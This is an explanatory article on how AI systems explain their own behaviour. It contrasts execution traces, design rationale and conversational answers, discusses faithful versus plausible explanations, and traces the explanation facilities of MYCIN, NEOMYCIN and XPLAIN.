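# How AI systems explain their own behaviour: technical traces and conversational answers

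## Three kinds of explanation a system can give

Explainable artificial intelligence is the branch of computer science that tries to make the decisions of automated systems understandable to the people who use them, repair them or live with the results. Early work centred on the expert systems of the 1970s and 1980s, which applied hand-written rules to problems such as medical diagnosis. Interest revived in the 2010s as machine learning spread into health care, commerce and law. Throughout, the word "explanation" has been used for a record of what the machine did, for its makers' reasons for building it that way, and for an answer that would satisfy the person asking. A system can have one of these without the others.

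### One stop in a doorway

Suppose a delivery robot in a hospital stops in a doorway. The floor ahead looks empty. A nurse with a trolley, stuck behind the robot, asks it why it has stopped. Its memory holds lines like these:

```
14:02:11  position: door 3, speed 0.8 m/s
14:02:12  front range sensor: object at 0.4 m
14:02:12  rule 17 (clearance below 0.5 m): true
14:02:12  motors: off
14:02:12  wait timer: 10 s
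```

That is an execution trace, an ordered record of the steps a system took in one run. It is accurate but doesn't help the nurse much.

An engineer would instead give the design rationale, which is the designers' reasons for building a system, or a rule in it, as they did. In trials, the range sensor could not tell a door frame from a hand at short distance, and the team preferred a robot that stops too often to one that crushes fingers. The log shows that rule 17 applied, but not why the rule exists or why its limit is half a metre. Those reasons may be in a design document or in somebody's memory, or they may be lost.

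The nurse wants something shorter: "My front sensor is picking up something close ahead. I'll check again in ten seconds." She can then object that there is nothing there and ask how to get the machine moving. A conversational explanation is an answer in ordinary language to a user's question, which the user can then question or dispute. The definition includes this further exchange because people use explanations this way. *A Grounded Interaction Protocol for Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (Madumal, Miller and colleagues, 2019) found people moving from explanation into argument and back across 398 recorded dialogues.

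A justification explains why an action was reasonable, not how it came about, and is easy to confuse with design rationale. A hospital manager might argue that the robot was right to stop, since a heavy machine should not push through a doorway when its sensors detect an obstruction. That argument would be just as good if the robot had actually stopped because its battery was flat. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017; published in a journal in 2019), a review of more than 250 publications, makes the same distinction.

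The philosopher Daniel Dennett, whom Miller cites, splits "why" into "how come?" and "what for?". Planets are spherical because of physics and chemistry, without anyone intending it, while ball bearings are spherical because a designer wanted them that way. The trace is a "how come?" explanation and the rationale is a "what for?" explanation, so the nurse can get quite different explanations of rule 17 from an engineer and a log, and both can be right.

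The kind of explanation needed depends on who is asking. A developer needs the trace to find the step where something went wrong, and the rationale before changing the rule. An investigator, for instance after an injury, needs both the trace and the rationale to tell a fault in one run from a fault in the design. The user needs a sentence she can act on. The person affected may never have touched the machine. For example, a patient whose medicine came late wants to know whether the delay was reasonable. The patient mostly wants a justification, but it is of little use unless somebody can check it against the trace.

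*Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (Bohlender and Köhl, 2019) defines explanation relative to an audience. Something explains a matter to a group only if working through it makes a representative member of that group understand the matter. The paper's example is a navigation system that sends a driver off the freeway and straight back on again because it has received a message about an accident. The message log explains the detour to an engineer but not to the average driver, who would understand a map symbol marking the accident.

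People also ask questions other than "why". Wachowiak, Coles and colleagues (2025), in *What Questions Should Robots Be Able to Answer?*, showed 100 people videos and written accounts of household robots at work and collected 1,893 questions. The largest share, 21.4 per cent, concerned details of how the robot had carried out the task. Participants rated questions about how a robot would cope with hypothetical difficulties and how it makes sure its actions are correct as the most important, while why-questions had the second-lowest average score. The participants were looking at short clips and had no trolley or blocked door to deal with, so the ranking might well change on a real ward. Still, a robot that logs only the causes of its actions could not answer many of their questions.

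### Why this rather than that

Most philosophers and psychologists who study everyday explanation think that a why-question leaves an alternative unstated. "Why did you stop?" usually means "Why did you stop rather than drive on?" Questions of this second form are called contrastive. Miller, following the philosopher Peter Lipton, calls the event that happened the fact and the expected alternative the foil.

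The answer to a "why" question depends on the foil, the alternative the asker has in mind. If someone asks why the robot stopped instead of slowing down, the answer is that rule 17 cuts the motors and has no setting for a lower speed. If they ask why it stopped when the robot before it went through, the answer is that the earlier robot carries a different sensor. If they ask why it stopped today when it passed the same door yesterday, the answer is that glare from sunlight on the polished floor this afternoon produced a false reading. The log contains the same five lines in each case, and they include neither the sunlight nor the other robot's sensor.

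A contrast also makes the explainer's job easier. Miller imagines a program that sorts pictures of insects and spiders. A full explanation of why it labelled a picture "beetle" would have to list legs, eyes, wings and the absence of a sting, but explaining why it chose "beetle" rather than "spider" only requires mentioning the six legs. However, people often leave the foil unspoken, and supplying "rather than not stopping" brings back the whole list of causes. Miller suggests treating the normal case as the default foil, because people mostly ask about what surprises them. The philosophers Jeroen Van Bouwel and Erik Weber do not accept that there is always a foil. They hold that some questions come from curiosity about how a fact fits into the world, and call for an unbroken causal story. That seems right for a robotics student, but much less so for the nurse.

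A counterfactual explanation describes what would have had to be different for the outcome to change. For example, if the sensor reading had been half a metre or more, the robot would have driven on. A contrastive answer also mentions something that did not happen, but its foil is an alternative outcome (driving on), while the counterfactual here is an alternative cause (a longer reading).

Anyone with access to the system can test a counterfactual explanation by changing the stated condition and running the system again. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) applies this test to language models, counting how often the edit a model proposes changes its own prediction. That rate rose by 12 percentage points with each doubling of model size. Passing the test shows that the condition affects the outcome, but in the robot's case it would not explain the choice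 of half a metre.

### Why a complete answer can be a bad one

The psychologist Denis Hilton gave the standard reason for not simply reading out a trace, even an accurate one, in 1990 and restated it in *A conversational model of causal explanation* (1991). Explanation has two stages. The explainer first works out what caused the event, then selects from that diagnosis whatever answers the particular person's question. Hilton's main example is the loss of the space shuttle Challenger, where cold weather stiffened the rubber seals in a booster rocket. The faulty seals answer a question about the shuttle's design, while the cold answers a question about the decision to launch that day. Both answers come from the same diagnosis and are equally likely to be true.

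Some experiments with a watch show that people judge truth and relevance separately. When people are told that a hammer hit a watch and the watch broke, they naturally blame the hammer. If they are also told that this was a routine factory test, they are more likely to blame a fault in the glass. Hilton found that the added context did not weaken his subjects' belief that the hammer blow had broken the watch, but they found that explanation less informative, less relevant and less good. "The robot stopped because its motors switched off" is similarly true but unhelpful.

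The rules that govern the second stage come from the philosopher Paul Grice. Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, sorts the maxims of cooperative talk under four headings:

- Quantity: give as much information as the exchange requires, and no more.
- Quality: do not say what you believe to be false, or what you lack adequate evidence for.
- Relation: be relevant.
- Manner: be clear, brief and orderly.

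Now suppose the robot recites its whole log, along with its battery level and software version. Although every word is true, the nurse will reasonably assume that the battery has something to do with the stop, because speakers do not normally mention things for no reason. Grice noted that surplus information can mislead hearers in this way.

Philip Tetlock and Richard Boettger tested something close to it, in experiments that Miller reviews. They told participants that a student studied either 3 or 31 hours a week and asked them to predict his grades. Irrelevant facts about the student moved both predictions towards the middle. The effect disappeared in a later study when the experimenters said they had picked the facts at random. So the extra facts affected the predictions because participants assumed somebody had chosen them for a purpose.

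The shortest answer is not necessarily the best one. Todd Kulesza and colleagues, also cited in Miller's review, gave people explanations of a song recommender that varied in correctness and completeness. Explanations that were both correct and complete produced the most accurate understanding, though people found them demanding to use. Participants least liked explanations that were correct but left out causes, and they asked for clarification more often when given these. A short first answer therefore works best when the listener can ask for the rest, which the system can supply only if it has kept it.

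### Faithful and plausible

The explanation "I stopped to let you through" would please the nurse because it is brief, relevant and clear, but it is unrelated to rule 17.

An explanation is faithful if it describes what actually produced the behaviour, and plausible if it sounds right to the listener. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), the usual reference for the distinction, point out in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that an explanation can have either property without the other. The polite answer is plausible but unfaithful. "It stopped because the sun came out" is faithful, given the glare, but would sound like a joke to most people. The sentence about the front sensor is arguably both. It is faithful even though no object was there, because the false reading is what stopped the robot. Explanations have to cover a system's mistakes as well as its successes, so Jacovi and Goldberg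 warn against grading them by what the system ought to have done.

They also argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful by inspecting it, since anyone who already understood the system's reasoning would not need one. Users doing better with the explanation than without it does not show that it is faithful either. They imagine a text classifier that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, but they would learn nothing about how the classifier works.

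Researchers disagree about how much this matters. Miller allows that a less likely but more convincing explanation may sometimes be better when the aim is to build trust or get someone to act well. Jacovi and Goldberg consider a judge who reads a program's prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation the judge believes to be the program's reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome in that case. *Aligning Faithful Interpretations with their Social Attribution* (2020) goes further and treats the pursuit of plausibility as an ethical issue in its own right. The case against unfaithful explanations looks stronger. Hearing one polite fiction does the nurse no harm, but she cannot tell which answers are fictions, and the engineer who gets her complaint will look for a courtesy feature that does not exist.

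Strict faithfulness is probably unrealistic, because any explanation shorter than the process it describes leaves something out, and Hilton's second stage consists of leaving things out. Jacovi and Goldberg therefore want researchers to measure degrees of faithfulness for particular tasks and inputs. Progress has been slow. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026) still describes this as an open problem, because researchers cannot observe a language model's decision process directly and have to rely on proxies whose results can vary between tasks and models. The robot is the easy case because its rules are numbered and someone can compare its explanation with the log.

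### Four questions to ask of any system

Systems differ in where this chain from event to answer breaks. Four questions locate the break:

1. What did the system, or its makers, record?
2. What did the user hear?
3. Did the answer come from the record?
4. What does the system do when it has no answer?

The record may hold a trace, a rationale, both or neither. *Towards Self-Explainable Cyber-Physical Systems* (Blumreiter, Greenyer and colleagues, 2019) outlines a way of keeping both. In its example, a driver must stop at roadworks although the road ahead looks free. The designers have written a reason in plain English beside each rule in the controller, such as that other cars are passing the obstacle from the opposite direction. When a rule applies, the system can retrieve its reason and reword it, with more detail for an engineer or fewer technical terms for a driver.

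What the user heard is usually the easiest thing to establish, but alone it proves very little. The robot's sentence about its front sensor could come from a program that looks up rule 17 and fills in the reading, or from a language model that received the nurse's question, had no access to the log and guessed correctly. Wachowiak and colleagues warn that without logs to draw on, a language model may make up its answers. Nor can one assume that a language model can observe its own workings. *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) argues that such a model produces its self-explanations (its own accounts in words of why or how it produced an output) by the same process as its predictions, without access to information about that process.

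Every system will eventually be asked a question its record does not cover. Grice describes this kind of situation as a clash, because the speaker cannot be as informative as the listener requires without going beyond the evidence. He says the speaker can instead state openly that they will not or cannot go on. Blumreiter and colleagues plan for the gap by having the system learn the new behaviour or refer it to human experts, so that an explanation may be available later or the next time it happens. The nurse would still have no explanation today, but the message "I have no record of why I stopped" would at least let her know to call an engineer.

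## MYCIN: answering questions from a record of rules

In the 1970s, researchers at Stanford University developed MYCIN, a computer program that advised doctors on bacterial infections. It asked a doctor questions about a patient and the laboratory cultures, then printed a list of likely organisms and recommended drugs. It also kept a record of every consultation and could use it to answer questions in English.

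MYCIN's explanations began as a debugging aid. *Explanation as a Topic of AI Research* (Buchanan and Shortliffe, 1984) describes a command called RULE, which Shortliffe had added to display the LISP code for the rule the program was trying. At the project's weekly meetings, the group noticed that the same rule in English would partly justify the question the program was asking a doctor. Randall Davis then renamed the command WHY, made it repeatable and added a second command, HOW.

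### Rules, certainty factors and goals

MYCIN's medical knowledge consisted mainly of if-then rules that the team had drawn from specialists. Rule 009, slightly tidied, looks like this:

```
IF    the organism is gram-negative
AND   the organism is a coccus
THEN  its identity is Neisseria (0.8)
```

The Gram stain is a laboratory dye that divides bacteria into two large groups. A coccus is a round bacterium, and *Neisseria* is a genus that includes one of the causes of meningitis.

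The 0.8 is a certainty factor, which Scott, Clancey and colleagues define in *Methods for Generating Explanations* as the strength of belief in the conclusion if the premise were definitely true. When the premise was uncertain, MYCIN multiplied the premise's certainty by this factor. If a doctor was 0.5 sure of the stain and certain of the shape, the premise took the lower value, and Rule 009 supported *Neisseria* at 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4. Two rules supporting the same conclusion with strengths x and y combined to x + y(1 − x), so 0.4 and 0.5 gave 0.7, and the total could never exceed 1. In one published consultation, the doctor gave *E. coli* a certainty of 0.3 as a guess, and three rules raised this in turn to 0.47, 0.55 and 0.74.

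MYCIN could print those running totals, but not the reasoning behind the arithmetic. Elsaesser complains in *Explanation of Probabilistic Inference for Decision Support Systems* (online since 2013) that most expert systems showed the rule but not how it changed the certainty. The numbers were also harder to interpret than they looked, because in many rules they combined the likelihood of a disease with a judgement of how much it would matter to miss it.

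The program worked backwards from a goal. To find an organism's identity, it collected every rule that could conclude something about identity and tried them one by one. If a rule's premise mentioned a fact that MYCIN did not yet have, finding that fact became a new goal, with its own rules to try. It asked the doctor for facts that no rule could supply, such as a laboratory result. So whenever MYCIN asked a question, it was testing a rule that could help it reach a higher goal.

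MYCIN stored this process in what its developers called the history tree. Here is part of one, redrawn from Scott and colleagues:

```
GOAL: identity of organism 1
      tried Rule 009 (failed), Rule 003 (succeeded)
  |
  |-- GOAL: gram stain of organism 1
  |         asked the doctor, question 11
  |
  |-- GOAL: category of organism 1
            tried Rule 037 (succeeded)
        |
        |-- GOAL: was the infection hospital-acquired?
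                  asked the doctor, question 15
```

Rule 009 failed because the organism was a rod, not a coccus. (The published drawing shows the clause about the stain as the cause, which must be a mistake, since the stain was negative as the rule requires.) The tree is an execution trace, like the hospital robot's log. But the robot's log only lists events in order, whereas each entry in the tree is placed below the goal it was meant to serve, so the program could look up what a step was for.

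Rules were fairly easy to translate into English because the rule language was so small. The team composed every rule from a library of 60 basic functions, each of which had a template with blanks. The last part of Rule 009 in LISP is `(CONCLUDE CNTXT IDENTITY NEISSERIA TALLY 800)`. The template for CONCLUDE lists what the slots hold: the object, the attribute, its value, the certainty of the premise and the certainty factor. MYCIN filled the blanks with stored English phrases and rendered 800 as "strongly suggestive evidence (.8)". A new rule needed no new text as long as its author used the standard functions. Because MYCIN generated the English from the rules, nobody had to update the explanations separately, and they were unlikely to misdescribe what the program did.

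### The session at question 15

In a session that Scott and colleagues published, MYCIN's 15th question is whether the patient caught the infection in hospital. The doctor types WHY instead of answering.

MYCIN first restates the question in full, asking why the information is important. "Why" has several meanings and the program could handle only this one, so the restatement at least shows the doctor which meaning it used. It then replies that the information will help to determine the organism's category, and prints Rule 037 in two parts. The first part lists what the consultation has established: the organism is gram-negative, rod-shaped and facultative, meaning that it can grow with or without oxygen. The second part covers what is still open. If the patient did not catch the infection in hospital, there is strongly suggestive evidence (0.8) that the organism belongs to the Enterobacteriaceae,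 the family that includes *E. coli*. The rule's other conclusion, weak evidence (0.1) for a different bacterium, comes last because it is irrelevant to the current goal.

When the doctor types WHY again, the program moves up one level in the tree. The category is needed to identify the organism, and the program shows Rule 003, which compares how the organism grows in air with how members of that category grow. Typing WHY more times would eventually lead to the consultation's top goal.

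The HOW command goes down the tree. Every line of the earlier answers has a number, so the doctor can type HOW 1.3 to ask how MYCIN established that the organism is facultative. MYCIN cites Rule 027, which gave 0.8 for facultative and 0.2 for anaerobic (unable to grow in oxygen). When the doctor then asks the same about the gram stain, MYCIN replies "You said so" and refers to question 11.

That last reply is blunt but good. It is true, it comes from the record, and it shows the doctor that the program has no evidence of its own about the stain. A doctor who doubts the stain now knows to go back to the laboratory. The session also meets Hilton's objection to reading out a whole trace reasonably well, since each reply covers one link and the doctor decides whether to go on. However, the program selects what to show mechanically, so a professor of medicine and a first-year student would get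 the same rule in the same words.

### The general question answerer

WHY and HOW covered the line of reasoning behind the question MYCIN was currently asking. For anything else, MYCIN had a general question answerer that accepted typed English during or after a consultation. Its developers described its language techniques as crude. A dictionary of about 1,400 words linked terms to medical parameters, and about 50 patterns sorted questions into types. Each type had its own routine for searching the rules or the history tree and filling in an answer template.

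Some questions were about the program's general knowledge, such as which sites in the body are normally sterile. Others were about a particular case. When a doctor asked why MYCIN had ruled out streptococcus, it searched for rules that could have concluded streptococcus and found only Rule 033. It replied that this rule requires a coccus and that the organism was already known to be a rod. This comes close to answering a contrastive question, but it explains only why MYCIN rejected streptococcus, and the doctor had to ask separately why it had chosen a different organism.

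MYCIN could also explain why it had not done something. When a doctor asked whether it had found out about the patient's blood count, it replied that it had never had reason to, and named the one rule that would have used the result. That rule concerned whether the organism was a contaminant, which had never come up either. An ordinary log records only what happened, so it cannot support such an answer. MYCIN produced it by comparing the tree with the full set of rules to find where the reasoning that would have led to the blood count had stopped. It could also handle some questions based on a mistake. If a doctor asked why it had not concluded that the organism was *E. coli* when it had, it explained how it had reached that conclusion.

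Most of MYCIN's limits in answering questions came from its inability to follow a dialogue. The doctor had to name the subject in full in every question about a case, for example ORGANISM-1, because MYCIN ignored the doctor's previous questions. It also had no general way to make comparisons, so to find out whether two organisms were the same, the doctor had to ask about each one and compare the answers. In seminars in 1979 and 1980, the Stanford group went through examples of inadequate replies. Buchanan and Shortliffe report that some simple questions could mean four or five different things, depending on what the user knew, what the program had determined about the patient and their earlier dialogue.

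The explanation routines also depended on the knowledge being written as rules. William Clancey, then a doctoral student on the project, worked on moving the procedure for choosing drugs from LISP code into rules so that the routines could use it.

### Rules without reasons

Clancey found a deeper problem when he tried to tutor medical students with MYCIN's rules. He based his tutoring program, GUIDON, on the theory that knowledge taken from experts could be taught to students. In *The Epistemology of a Rule-Based Expert System*, Clancey (1981) calls it "completely surprising" how little the explanation facility could help a student.

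His example, in the later version of the paper, *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring*, is a rule against prescribing the antibiotic tetracycline to children under eight. The rule exists because the drug binds in growing bone, which discolours the permanent teeth, and people do not want blackened teeth. MYCIN contained none of this reasoning. It could cite the rule and print it in English, but a student who asked why the rule was correct would get only the rule itself.

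Clancey thinks the missing steps were mostly not part of the experts' conscious reasoning. Doctors often cannot explain why the rules they follow are correct, or they offer reasons so slowly and tentatively that they are clearly not reporting steps they consciously take. The steps between the child's age and the decision are the same for every patient, so a doctor doesn't need to go through them each time, and MYCIN could give good advice without them.

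The reasons behind a rule matter when a case is unusual. A doctor who knows about the teeth can decide to prescribe tetracycline anyway if the infection might kill the child. Clancey also mentions an outbreak of *Coccidioides* meningitis in the San Francisco Bay Area among people who had not visited the San Joaquin Valley, where the organism normally lives. Newspapers reported that freak winds had carried it to them. A specialist who understands how the disease spreads can make sense of that, but a program with only the rules cannot.

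Adding reasons to a rule raises the problem of where to stop, because every step could be split into smaller ones. An explanation of the tetracycline rule soon gets into chemical bonding. Clancey argues that an explanation satisfies people once it connects with something they already understand, which in this case is the stained teeth for most people. He tested the idea with a program that took MYCIN's 40 diagnostic rules for bacterial meningitis and restated their evidence as steps in the usual course of an infection: an organism enters the body, travels to a site, multiplies and causes symptoms. For a rule connecting alcoholism with one kind of meningitis, the program printed an explanation much more useful to a student than a certainty factor: alcoholism lets organisms from the mouth and throat reach the lungs and makes the patient more susceptible to infection.

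Clancey accepts an inaccurate explanation when the aim is only to help someone remember a rule. Medical students learned that low glucose in the spinal fluid suggests bacterial meningitis by picturing bacteria eating the glucose. Biologists have discredited that account, though he still calls it a useful mnemonic. The explanation is plausible but not faithful to the biology, and it would be a poor guide for anyone deciding when to break the rule.

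### The strategy hidden in the order

Clancey's other criticism is about the order in which MYCIN did things. Rule 543 connects steroid treatment with certain bacteria. Its premise has four clauses: the infection is meningitis, only circumstantial evidence is available, the meningitis is bacterial, and the patient is taking steroids.

The order of these clauses makes no logical difference, but MYCIN tested them from first to last. It therefore established whether the patient had meningitis before considering which kind, and the kind before looking for a particular organism. By choosing this order, the rule's author built in a sensible strategy of working from the general to the specific. However, the program contained only the clauses, not the reason for their order, so it could not tell a doctor why it had considered meningitis before bacterial meningitis.

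Other clauses had other unstated purposes. For example, one rule requires that the patient be over 17 and an alcoholic. The age clause prevents MYCIN from asking the doctor a pointless question about a child's drinking, but the rule doesn't distinguish it from the medical evidence.

MYCIN tried the rules for a goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. Clancey describes this order as "completely arbitrary". If the program asked about alcoholism before steroids, the only reason might be that Rule 535 comes before Rule 543. In other cases the order of questions followed a strategy that MYCIN could not state, and it could not tell a doctor which explanation applied.

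To describe what was missing, Clancey distinguishes three kinds of knowledge that lie behind a rule:

| Kind of knowledge | What it contains | Example from Rule 543 |
|---|---|---|
| Structural | The categories that organise diseases and findings | Steroid treatment is one of several conditions that weaken a patient's defences |
| Strategic | The plan that determines which goals and questions come first | Consider factors that would widen the list of possible diagnoses |
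| Support | The facts that justify the rule | Steroids impair the immune response, so bacteria that normally live in the body can cause an infection |

Structural knowledge connects a general strategy to a particular disease. A program can follow the strategy "consider common causes first" for meningitis only if the common causes are labelled as such. The strategy can then be stated without medical terms, and a student can apply it to a disease the program has never covered.

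Most of this knowledge belongs to MYCIN's design rationale, and much of it existed only in the heads of the people who wrote the rules. Working it out took many hours of consultation with them. The obvious remedy is to record such reasons while writing the program, as the XPLAIN project set out to do.

### How NEOMYCIN stated its strategy

Clancey's own remedy was to rebuild the rule base as a new program, NEOMYCIN, which separated the strategy from the medicine. *Strategic Explanations for a Diagnostic Consultation System* (Hasling, Clancey and Rennels, 1983) describes a strategy made up of 30 tasks, such as testing a hypothesis, and 74 metarules, which are rules for deciding what to do next. None of them mentioned medicine. One metarule was to pursue unusual causes if there were any. When the current hypothesis was bacterial meningitis, NEOMYCIN looked up which causes were labelled "unusual"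 in its classification of diseases and added them to its list of hypotheses.

The program recorded every task it started and every metarule that succeeded, with the current hypothesis and the questions that resulted. It answered WHY by naming the task and the condition that had made the metarule apply, and HOW by listing the actions it had taken and would take next.

Unlike MYCIN, NEOMYCIN explained its questions by describing an approach that a student could use with the next patient. When MYCIN asked whether the patient had caught the infection in hospital, its explanation cited the three laboratory findings and the certainty factor of Rule 037. When NEOMYCIN asked whether a patient called Mary had recently been in hospital, it explained that it was looking generally into her medical history to round out the diagnostic information, and that it still had some general questions to ask.

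NEOMYCIN could also give different reasons for questions that came from the same task. While testing hypotheses, it asked Mary about fever and about granulomas (small clumps of inflamed tissue). It explained that it asked the first question because fever is strongly associated with infection, and the second because granulomas make tuberculosis more likely. The wording also varied a little with the audience. A system designer would read that a finding "triggers" a hypothesis, while a medical expert would read that the two are strongly associated.

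This was a real improvement, but NEOMYCIN still could not explain the order of the metarules themselves. For example, it compared diseases at the same level before looking at their subtypes, but nothing in the program stated this preference. Hasling and colleagues list three things the system might explain in future: the order of the metarules, their justifications, and why a metarule failed. NEOMYCIN also lacked support knowledge, so it still could not have told a student about the teeth. In trials, users needed to understand the medical concepts before they could appreciate an explanation of strategy, which is a drawback in a program meant for teaching.

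### What became of the approach

Buchanan and Shortliffe mention a survey of 200 physicians in which high-quality explanation ranked as the most important requirement for a clinical advice program. Most software, though, offered them only the original WHY and HOW commands. The Stanford group built both into EMYCIN, a version of MYCIN without the medical knowledge, to which other developers could add their own rules. In 1990 Tong observed in *An Explanation Facility for a Grammar Writing System* that almost all commercial expert system shells, the ready-made kits for building such programs, had adopted MYCIN's kind of explanation. It spread because a program that reasons with rules produces the trace anyway, while people have to supply strategic and support knowledge.

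In *A Systematic Review and Taxonomy of Explanations*, Nunes and Jannach (2020) reviewed papers on explanations in what they call advice-giving systems, which include expert systems and the recommender systems of online shops. They searched four databases in August 2016, found 1,209 papers and kept 217. The review was first published in 2017, before language models became common.

Of the 217 papers, 190 proposed a technique for generating explanations or described a tool that provided them. Systems based on explicit knowledge appeared 142 times and those based on machine learning 51 times. Of the knowledge-based systems, 79 used rules, and 61 of those dated from the 1980s and 1990s. In 37 studies, users could ask why the system had asked for a piece of information, as they could with MYCIN's WHY. Only 13 studies had systems that could explain why they had not reached some other result, and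 10 had systems that could explain what would happen if the input were different.

Nunes and Jannach conclude that most of the explanations were inference traces, often turned into sentences, and that such traces are often not helpful to end users. This criticism is stronger because they had excluded systems whose explanations were meant for data scientists, so the traces they counted were intended for the person making the decision.

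Still, the evidence that traces fail is weaker than the conclusion suggests. Only 40 of the 190 papers on techniques and tools, and only 5 of the 89 on tools alone, included any evaluation beyond a toy example. The review's tables also include two user studies that compared a trace with a justification and with an account of strategy, roughly Clancey's distinction, with different results. In one, the justification was the most persuasive. In the other, people found the trace more useful than either alternative and made better decisions with it.

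## XPLAIN: recording why the program was written as it was

In the spring of 1979, William Swartout, a doctoral student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), had medical students and fellows try a program that advised on doses of the heart drug digitalis. They asked questions aloud as they thought of them, and he tried to answer, recording the sessions on tape.

Digitalis is a drug that strengthens and steadies the heartbeat. It is hard to prescribe because an effective dose is close to a poisonous one, the signs of poisoning are subtle, and some patients are much more sensitive than others. The program, MIT's Digitalis Therapy Advisor, asked a doctor about the patient, recommended doses and adjusted them according to the patient's response.

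Swartout (1981), in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs*, found three kinds of question in the transcripts. Some were about the program's method. One user asked how it calculated its "body store goal", which was a little lower than the user had expected. Others asked for a justification. One user asked why the program was temporarily reducing the dose, and Swartout explained that the patient was about to have surgery, which can make people more sensitive to digitalis. The third kind was about what the program's own questions meant. When it asked whether the patient's renal function was stable, one user hesitated because the patient's kidney function was abnormal but not changing, and Swartout confirmed that this counted as stable.

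He made no formal analysis of the tapes, so the trials show that people ask such questions but not how often.

### Answers from stored text and from code

The simplest way for a program to answer questions is canned text, where the programmer has to predict every question and store an answer to it. Swartout's example is an error message saying that the patient is too young for the program to treat. Canned text can include a justification, but nothing ties it to the code, so a programmer who changes the age limit may forget to change the message. Because the program has no model of what a message means, it also cannot give a more general version or compare one answer with another.

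The Advisor instead translated its own code into English, much as MYCIN did. This is a condensed version of its explanation of how it checked for hypercalcaemia, or too much calcium in the blood:

```
To check sensitivity due to calcium:
   if serum calcium is above 10, or the patient gets calcium by drip:
        reduction factor for hypercalcaemia = 0.75
        put hypercalcaemia on the list of reasons
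   otherwise:
        take hypercalcaemia off the list of reasons
        reduction factor for hypercalcaemia = 1.00
```

An explanation made in this way always agrees with the code. However, the only hint that the patient will get less of the drug is the phrase "reduction factor". The lines about the list of reasons are bookkeeping the program needs to record why it made a reduction, and a doctor would never think of them as steps in treatment. If a user typed WHY when the program prompted for the calcium level, it displayed a reply stating that its top goal was to begin therapy, that checking sensitivities was one step in this, and that it was now checking the sensitivity due to calcium. The reply did not explain what calcium had to do with digitalis.

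The programmers added the calcium check because they knew that high calcium and digitalis disturb the heart in the same way. But the program could run correctly without that fact, so they did not need to include it. Swartout compares this to baking a cake, which a cook can do without knowing why the recipe includes baking powder. In MYCIN's case, Clancey called this kind of missing knowledge "support knowledge".

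### How XPLAIN wrote the Advisor

Swartout's solution was to have a computer write the Advisor and record how it did so. He had first planned to write such records by hand because he expected automatic programming to be too hard, but then found that a system with enough knowledge to explain a program needed only a little more to write it. *XPLAIN* (Swartout, 1983) describes in full the resulting system, which he used to rebuild major portions of the Advisor.

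XPLAIN started from two separate bodies of knowledge. One, the domain model, contained facts about the heart and the drug digitalis, represented as states joined by causal arrows. Low potassium, high calcium and a higher level of digitalis each had an arrow to increased automaticity, a state in which other parts of the heart tend to take over from its natural pacemaker. Another arrow led from there to ventricular fibrillation, a dangerous disturbance of the heart's rhythm. The model contained no instructions about what to do. Swartout compares it to what medical students learn in class in their first two years, before they spend two more years watching doctors at work.

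The domain principles supplied the "how to" knowledge. Here is the one for anticipating an overdose, reworded slightly:

```
GOAL        anticipate the toxicity of a DRUG
RATIONALE   some FINDING causes a dangerous DEVIATION, and
            more of the DRUG causes that DEVIATION too
METHOD      if the FINDING is present, reduce the dose
            if not, keep the dose as it is
```

The words in capitals on the right are placeholders. The principle isn't specific to digitalis, so it could work for another drug with a different domain model.

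The Writer, the part of XPLAIN that wrote the code, began with a single abstract goal, "administer digitalis", and split it into more specific goals. For each one, it looked for a principle with a matching goal and chose the most specific if there were several. When it reached "anticipate toxicity", it found the principle above and searched the domain model for every finding that fitted the rationale. Swartout's simplified example had two, low potassium and high calcium. The Writer copied the method for each finding, filled in the blanks, and continued until only built-in operations such as multiplication remained, which made up the finished program.

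The Writer also needed a way to handle patients with both low potassium and high calcium. It treated this as another goal, and found a principle for making the two reductions one after the other. The principle applied only if neither finding was a cause of the other, because the program would otherwise reduce the dose twice for one underlying problem. Having both findings also had to be worse than having one, and each reduction had to multiply the dose by a number below one, since repeated subtraction might produce a negative dose.

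Along the way the Writer left behind what Swartout calls the refinement structure, a tree with the most abstract goal at the top and the program's basic operations at the bottom. Part of it looked roughly like this:

```
administer digitalis
  |
  |-- anticipate toxicity
        |
        |-- if serum potassium is low, reduce the dose
        |-- if serum calcium is high, reduce the dose
```

The Writer also saved the facts it had matched at each step. The refinement structure recorded the reasoning that produced the program, so it was the same for every patient, unlike MYCIN's history tree, which recorded the reasoning in one consultation. XPLAIN could also keep an execution trace of each run.

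### Why the program asked about potassium

When the rebuilt Advisor asked for the patient's potassium level, a doctor could again type WHY. The reply now began with the purpose of the question, which was to anticipate digitalis toxicity. It then explained that low potassium increases automaticity, which may bring on ventricular fibrillation, and that more digitalis also increases automaticity. The program would therefore reduce the dose if it found low potassium.

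The next question was about calcium. If the doctor typed WHY again, the answer was shorter, because XPLAIN kept track of what it had already explained. It left out the part about fibrillation, noted that high calcium "also" increases automaticity, and said that it would reduce the dose as it did for potassium. This is a small example of Grice's maxim of quantity, and it would have been hard to achieve with canned text.

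These answers justify the lower dose. They are also the design rationale, because the Writer used those causal links to produce the code. One could test this by deleting the link from calcium to automaticity and running the Writer again, which would produce a program with no calcium check. A canned message with the same wording would fail this test, because changing or deleting the message would not remove the check.

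The record also improved answers about method. Asked how it checked sensitivities in general, the old Advisor printed seven steps, six of which began "I check sensitivity due to" and named a factor such as calcium or potassium. It did not explain what these factors had in common or what it would do if it found one. XPLAIN could translate the domain principle itself, so it explained that it looks for findings that cause a dangerous deviation also caused by digitalis, and reduces the dose if it finds one. It then listed the findings. Swartout describes this level of reasoning as "compiled out" of ordinary code, so explanations produced from that code can give only a vague heading or a long list of details.

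To deal with the bookkeeping, the person writing a principle could mark any step with a viewpoint, which specified the kind of reader who should see it. Doctors did not see steps marked as computer matters, but a programmer maintaining the system could choose to see them. One mark in a principle covered every piece of code the Writer made from it. XPLAIN could not work out which viewpoint a given user needed, so a person had to set it.

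Swartout attributes the better explanations mostly to the refinement structure and not to his English generator, which he kept simple. The comparison supports him, because polishing the old Advisor's clumsy sentences would not have added the missing reference to automaticity.
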